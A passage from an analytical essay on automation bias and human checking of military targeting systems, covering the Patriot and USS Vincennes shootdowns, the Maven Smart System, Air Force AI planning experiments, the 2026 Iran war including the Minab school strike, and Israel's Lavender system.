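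The crews therefore did not understand limits of the system that the Army already knew about. An instructor could have explained the most important one, that Patriot sometimes shows a friendly aircraft as a missile, in one sentence. However, the battery that shot down the Tornado had already lost most of its ways of checking a track by the time the aircraft appeared.

Hawley argues in *Patriot Wars* that operators often need deep knowledge of how an automated system works, including how its algorithms determine its behaviour, and that they should practise on difficult cases that expose its errors. He wrote a paper warning about Patriot's automation in 1992, so he has some stake in the conclusion that ignoring such warnings caused the shootdowns. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training operators to trust the system.

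The Army later began to teach trainees how to question Patriot's classifications, though Hawley says training did not get much longer. When the Army tested new software in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. The crews in the test had again received poor training, so nobody could tell how much of the problem came from the software.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

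On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing some 290 people. Technicians extracted a second-by-second record from the ship's data tapes for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), and this record contradicted much of what the crew had reported.

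| | Aegis data tapes | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbed steadily to 13,500 feet | Descending shortly before the decision to fire |
| Identification signal | The code that air traffic control had assigned | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles off the centre line | Veered off the airway into an attack position |

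The military code appeared only once. The operator's console picked up identification signals from a distance that he set, and this setting did not follow an aircraft as it moved. He had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas. Signals carried unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions, so the console may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else challenged the identification.

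The reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain. They came from a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, whose console would have shown it climbing. Three others supported his report, possibly because they had heard him say it. The ship's senior air-warfare officer passed the report to the captain, Will Rogers, without looking at the altitude reading on the console in front of him. The air-warfare officer told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and by one general's estimate he had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came close.

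A Navy medical team suggested that stress had led the coordinator to see what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a mix-up of track numbers. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had switched the airliner to the number that another ship, USS Sides, was using for it, and had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. He was told that 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet. The mix-up explains the mistake better than stress alone, but the coordinator reported a descent several times, so both may have contributed.

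Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who ran the regional command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft could have attacked from its true altitude and was still approaching without answering warnings.

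### Whether the crew overruled Aegis

In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. But Crowe wrote in the US Department of Defense report that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that this was a matter for human judgement. The crew had first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" and then entered it as an F-14. Aegis was therefore storing the crew's mistake and had made no identification for them to reject.

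Aegis held accurate data, which the crew misreported. Even reading the data correctly would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and followed commercial routes. But a steady climb inside an airway would still have been a good reason to hesitate.

The crew needed to check the altitude reading and to know which labels came from sensors and which a colleague had entered. Teaching officers to trust Aegis more might not have prevented the mistake, because even an officer who trusted it completely would have seen an F-14 label beside the track.

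Trust in Aegis may have done harm. The captain of USS Sides, a less advanced ship nearby, judged the aircraft to be an airliner because his radar showed it climbing and it gave off none of an F-14's electronic emissions. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave Vincennes a better picture. Nobody can know whether Rogers would have listened.

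### How the Army and the Navy set up their crews

In a CSET study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. They argue that procedures, doctrine, training and certification can lead crews to rely on similar technology in very different ways.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley learned from an engineer that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. For Safeguard, hesitating could have been far worse than a false alarm, and there was little friendly traffic to mistake for a target. The Army originally told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi ballistic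 missiles in 1991, and their apparent success made the Army complacent.

On Vincennes, the captain launched the missiles by turning a firing key. The ship's close-in gun was in automatic mode, but its "hold fire" setting was on. The machine could not have fired at the airliner until people had made several decisions.

The crews' preparation differed too. After 1991 the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. Vincennes went to the Gulf with top readiness ratings. Its crew had practised picking out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic near an air base in the Philippines, and had completed three exercises on the rules of engagement. But the Navy sent the ship early, so it missed two exercises meant to prepare crews for the Gulf, and one of the officers coordinating its air defence had not finished qualifying for the post.

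Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can reduce automation bias and still have accidents, especially when people are under stress. The Vincennes case clearly illustrates the stress, but it is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach reduced automation bias, because showing that would require knowing how often Aegis crews caught the system's errors. The two services also had different jobs. Patriot crews were defending against ballistic missiles, and even Hawley accepts that people cannot keep up with a mass missile attack without extensive automation.

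After the 2003 shootings, the Army tried adding a coordination centre to Patriot battalions, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, because it had concluded that two people in a van could no longer handle engagements. A larger team has more people who might notice a mistake, but four members of the Vincennes crew in that ship's combat information centre agreed that a climbing airliner was descending.

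### Separating the causes

The inquiries list many causes without measuring their shares. Sorting them by type makes it easier to see what more understanding could have changed.

| Cause | Tornado | F-18 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the method | Crew may not have known how broad the criteria for a missile were | Director did not know, or forgot, that a ready launcher would fire | Crew did not allow for the fixed listening distance or the changed track number |
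| Ignorance of limits | Training left out known misclassifications | Training encouraged belief in false tracks as well as real ones | One stray signal became a firm identification |
| Display design | A missile symbol that hid weak evidence | Not clear from the inquiries | Large screens could not show altitude |
| Stress and time | A minute or less | Apparent missile attack | Gun battle, jammed gun and less than a minute |
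| Command pressure | Training to engage early | A wish to avoid another mistake while staying ready | Warnings of attack and a duty to protect the ship |

The parts of the method that crews did not understand were all simple rules. A crew could learn in an afternoon that a missing reply counts towards a hostile classification, that a ready launcher in automatic mode will fire, and that the computer may change a track's number. None of this requires knowing how the radar or its code works. The accidents are therefore good evidence for teaching operators how their settings and the system's inputs affect its behaviour, but much weaker evidence for teaching them the full technical method.

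A better display could have made some of this knowledge unnecessary. Crowe suggested changing the large screens on Aegis ships to show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and putting vital data where the captain and his assistants could see them together. This would probably have been more reliable than teaching officers to consult a small readout, because the air-warfare officer already knew how to use his readout but didn't look at it.

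Stress limits what training can do. When the gun jammed, Vincennes turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell onto the floor of the combat information centre. Crist recommended that the Navy include overload and stress in simulated battles and measure how people performed. An officer who has found errors only in a quiet classroom may miss them when colleagues are shouting that a fighter is coming.

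Command pressure may have mattered even more. After an attack on USS Stark in 1987, the Navy had stressed to its captains that they could respond before being shot at. There had also been intelligence warnings of an attack around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Crowe believed that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the crew would probably have acted the same way. If he was right, a better understanding of Aegis might not have saved the airliner unless the Navy had also changed how its captains responded to aircraft they could not identify.

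### The uses that no inquiry examined

Investigators study a system after something has gone wrong, so they cannot say how often crews follow its wrong advice. If Patriot crews received two false missile warnings during the war and fired both times, they followed wrong advice every time. If they received 40 and fired twice, the rate was only 5 per cent, and their training would look much better. The experiments with cadets could measure this rate, but a crew that correctly ignores a false warning in war may never report it. Hawley mentions several stories of near misses from 1991, but these do not establish how many there were.

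The inquiries are also incomplete on the accidents themselves. The Americans asked Iran for the airliner's flight recorder and the recovered wreckage but did not have them for their investigation. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified. In each case, armed forces or their advisers judged their own side's people and equipment. They did not always agree. Crist censured the air-warfare officer on Vincennes for failing to check his information, but Crowe and the defence secretary had the censure withdrawn.

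An inquiry can also understate the risks of caution. The training that led crews to shoot down two friendly aircraft also prepared them to engage all nine missiles, and nobody knows how many of those a more sceptical crew would have let through. After the F-18 shooting, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission. Getting permission would often take too long to stop a ballistic missile. The restriction did no harm in that war only because Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

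## AI in working headquarters and recent wars

Investigators were able to explain the Patriot and Aegis accidents using recordings and witness accounts. Armed forces have released much less about the AI their headquarters use now. Officials often report its speed and number of users, but seldom its error rate. The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the US military built to find targets and now also uses for supplies, reports and budgets.

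### From sensor data to a ranked list

Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Before Maven, analysts consulted several systems that could not exchange data, and sometimes compared printouts from different terminals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimates that analysts then spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

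Maven now gathers most of the information. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target. Analysts review these detections, which appear on a map that also shows friendly forces. The staff decide which detections are lawful targets, rank them by priority and send a request up the chain of command. For each target, another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or guns that could hit it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same system.

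Maven also includes a language model, which until 2026 was Anthropic's Claude. A former technology chief for Maven said such models can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

An officer can check some of these steps much better than others. Without knowing how either algorithm works, she can check a yellow box against the picture inside it, and a ranked list of aircraft against their distances and fuel. If a language model summarises 5,000 detections, she can open only a few of them. She also has no reason to look at a picture without a box. Suppose there are 100 missile launchers and the model boxes 60. Careful analysts could remove every false box and still miss the other 40. Finding 60 may still be a big improvement, because much drone footage went unwatched before Maven.

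By the time a request reaches the commander, software and junior staff have narrowed her choices. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that human approval at this point comes too late. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not ensure control. Annett and Giordano want developers to build the commander's priorities into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights. This is a sensible aim, but they describe no test of it. A commander would also need to understand what the weights do before she could approve them, which requires more knowledge of the method than approving single strikes does.

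### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

This is good evidence that Maven saves labour, but the comparison was about efficiency, and Probasco gives no error rates for either cell. One cell was working in a war and the other in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets. The 20 people also had help from at least 21 companies that contributed software, some of which sent engineers to work beside the soldiers.

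Army leaders hope units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, and only one person looked at each target, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is long enough to compare a yellow box with a clear picture of a tank, but probably not to find out who is inside a building.

The soldiers learned about the system's limits by using it. They noticed that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They could do this because the exercises let them see mistakes, and the developers released new versions in 90-day cycles and were there to hear complaints. Their experience supports Nathan Wood's argument that familiarity can matter more than explanations.

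Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that US officials told Bloomberg that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. In older tests it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts. Current models are probably better, but an officer who knew only the system's average accuracy would still trust it too much in a desert.

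### Maven's spread in 2026

Few of today's users have had the same chance to learn. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. At least half of the September users therefore had less than nine months' experience. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that the Marine Corps widened its access again on 1 October. Two officers from I Corps, an Army headquarters, said in a War Room podcast (2026) that their headquarters adopted the system in six weeks.

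In March the Army was preparing an eight-hour practical course for Maven operators. The official in charge of the training plan said that units were getting the system so fast that training had to follow as quickly as possible (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). In eight hours an instructor can teach students to use the screens and warn them about snow and decoys. But students will see far fewer failures than the soldiers in Scarlet Dragon did, unless the instructor collects examples to show them.

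NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. NATO's security board also cleared it to run on classified networks. The clearance is about protecting secrets, so it is not evidence that the system's recommendations are accurate. The system can work with any AI model, including those of Mistral and Meta, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, but test results for one language model don't carry over to another.

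The US military has the same problem and less time to solve it. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon make "any lawful use" of Claude, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the model within six months. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that in May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models for its most secret networks from one to eight. Its strategy also calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release, which is too little time to find failures that occur only in certain seasons. They criticize the Pentagon for not expanding its evaluation capacity to match.

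According to ArcaMax, a Pentagon memo of 9 March said that making Maven a formal programme would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for its performance. If the Pentagon does this, commanders could eventually have the failure records they need. But speed is easier to promote than testing, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the September conference that the result of the Pentagon's work on Maven was "magic on the battlefield".

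### The US Air Force's planning exercises

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, that compared AI tools with human staff on planning tasks. The second involved planning attacks on a list of targets using only the aircraft and weapons provided. The third added problems such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

| | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
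| Second experiment, quality | No percentage published | "On par" with humans overall, with one tool at 70% valid |
| Third experiment, speed | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Third experiment, workable plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that some of the AI plans in the second experiment would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather (Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)). He expected that people would have to check AI plans for the foreseeable future. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of the official press release. The human plans also had errors, so his caution is compatible with the press release's account.

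An officer could not check every plan produced at that speed. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University. At one minute per solution, an officer would need more than 100 hours to check the output of one tool. She would have to check only the few plans the tool ranked highest, and those may be worse than average. For example, a plan that ignores cloud cover can use the nearest aircraft, whatever sensor it carries, so it will look faster than a plan that accounts for the clouds.

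The impressive 97 per cent in the third experiment comes from the best of several tools, whereas the 48 per cent describes typical human performance. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the official account, does not give the other tools' scores. The human score is also lower than a headquarters would normally achieve, because the organisers chose problems outside the participants' training, gave them one hour and deliberately put them under stress. Most participants knew mainly about air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training.

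The Air Force counted a plan as workable if it was "viable and tactically valid". Neither Henley nor Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiments, has publicly explained how the judges decided this, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Nobody carried out the plans, so the judges' opinion was the only test. The result also does not show that the developers had fixed the weather errors, because the simulation could not fully include weather. The organisers added its effects by hand, as closed airfields or delays, so the tools may never have had to choose a sensor for a cloudy day.

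Ohlund also said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the people and the tools had received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but that the company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them. A commander who knew this would ask who would prepare the data in a war. Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that they covered only one of the 13 steps needed for an executable plan.

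Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, was sceptical at first but came to trust the system more after she found that some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions", which gave her a start but needed more work. This looks like calibrated trust, because she trusted the tool more but still expected to correct it. It is harder to say how she would have treated a tool that was right 97 per cent of the time.

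### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Stanley has said on the record that Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The first day had more than 1,000 targets. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026).

It is less clear how much of this pace was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say it was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison separates Maven's effect from the effects of having more aircraft and missiles available or years to prepare a target list.

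Press reports also established that the military used Claude through Maven, but accounts of how it was used differ. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a former naval intelligence officer writes that Maven's algorithms identified potential targets, and Claude helped planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets. A model that reorders a list of air bases that people have already examined can do much less damage than one that proposes new targets. Officials have not said publicly whether Claude mostly ranked existing targets or proposed new ones. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed.

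Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that his forces used advanced AI tools to help pick targets and that humans gave the approval, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. A person who described the usual checks to The Intercept (2026) said that staff compare a target with other intelligence and look at the site and any civilians there as close to the strike as possible. That is how the process should work, but the public record doesn't show how often staff followed it.

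A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not measure the attention each target got, because many people work at once and can study a fixed building for months before a war. The danger of preparing so early is that the building's use may change before the attack.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iran says that 168 children died. Other counts differ, but all put total deaths at 150 or more.

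The US government had published no findings on the Minab school strike by mid-October. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the results of the Pentagon's investigation. Lawmakers demanded the results that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the partisan site Crust News, cites an October Bloomberg story that the Pentagon would hold the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

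Unnamed officials told journalists the preliminary findings in March. The school had once been part of the neighboring Iranian base, which the US military was attacking. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources gave The Washington Post (2026) and the Associated Press similar accounts, so this is the best-supported part of the story. The error could have happened without AI, because an outdated database entry would also have misled officers working from a paper list.

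The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) covers later reporting by CNN, whose three sources said that the software for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If this is right, the staff knew what they needed to know about the limits of their data, and more training in how AI works would hardly have helped. A rule that blocked any strike on old data until somebody had looked at a recent picture might have saved the school.

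Such a rule would have slowed targeting somewhat. If a fresh check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about a day's work for 40 analysts on 12-hour shifts. If only one target in ten relied on old data, four analysts could do it in a day. Analysts could also have done the checks before the war, since buildings don't move. The haste therefore seems to have been a choice, whereas a Patriot crew that sees a missile symbol on its screen has to decide quickly.

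The evidence that AI was to blame is weaker. Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, together with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. A partisan newsletter relayed this under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which mentions only one of those causes. "Overreliance" could mean that a model proposed the school as a target, that it moved the school up the list, or that staff skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it. Better testing might prevent the first two errors, while the third calls for clear orders about who checks what. Only the full review could show which of these happened, if any.

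### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The best-known claim of hasty checking concerns Israel's use of AI in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. A related system, Gospel, recommends buildings to attack.

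The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Georgia Tech's article classes both Lavender and Gospel as decision-support systems because humans make the final decisions. That classification is correct, but it applies even when a person approves a name after 20 seconds. The military's account and the one it denied could both be partly true if the rules required an independent examination and some units did not carry it out. Records of what each analyst opened, and for how long, would help settle the dispute, but they are not public.

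What the officers checked matters more than how many seconds they took, though the seconds have attracted most of the attention. Checking that a target is a man can reveal that a militant's phone now belongs to a woman, but not that the man using it is a policeman or a relative with a similar name. The officers told Abraham that they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone. If so, even ten minutes would have achieved little without other evidence to look at.

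According to the same report, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved it for wide use. An error rate of one in ten would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked out of 37,000. On this account, the commanders knew the error rate, having measured it much as a tester would advise, and decided to accept it. One source also said that the number of names depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a militant. People chose that threshold and could have set it higher.

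The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order at the start of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. A limit like that applies whether a person or a machine finds the target, and knowing how Lavender's algorithm worked would not have changed it.

Haste still mattered. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at twenty seconds each and more than 3,000 hours at five minutes each. An army could allow for the longer checks by taking more time overall or by attacking fewer people. The officers in Abraham's report seem to have treated Lavender's list much like an order, whereas the Israeli personnel in the later experiments on explanations were more reluctant to approve strikes when the intelligence came from AI. Those participants had no real commander pressing them for more targets.

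### Routine staff work

Maven is expanding from targeting into routine headquarters work. Stanley says it is now used for logistics, supply chains, readiness and budget data (Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*), and that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps has ordered its units to use a Maven app for their situation reports. One of Maven's language-model tools helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. Outside Maven, the Pentagon's general AI portal added ChatGPT and Grok in August (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

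The Pentagon has not published figures for any of these uses on how often the output is wrong, how many reports a summary leaves out, or how often an officer corrects it. It is also unclear who decides when a person can stop checking. Stanley told the September conference that the department was good at tactical uses of data, but not yet at connecting its supply data back to the factories. A fuel or ammunition forecast built on those data deserves less trust than Maven's reputation in targeting might suggest.

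Using one system for everything makes it easier to mistake success at one function for reliability at another. A supply officer who has heard that Maven helped to strike 13,000 targets may assume that its forecasts are equally good, although a different model produces them from different data. The shared screen doesn't show her this difference. Lee and See's work on trust implies that she would need a separate record of how well each function performs.

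The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some of these records secret. If an enemy learned that Maven missed vehicles under a certain kind of netting, it could use that netting to hide its own. But the error rate for budget summaries would be of little use to an enemy, and auditors with security clearances could examine the records that stay secret. Outsiders may soon learn even less. In November experts urged the Pentagon's AI office, which had just changed its name and redesigned its website, to publish as much as it used to (Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).
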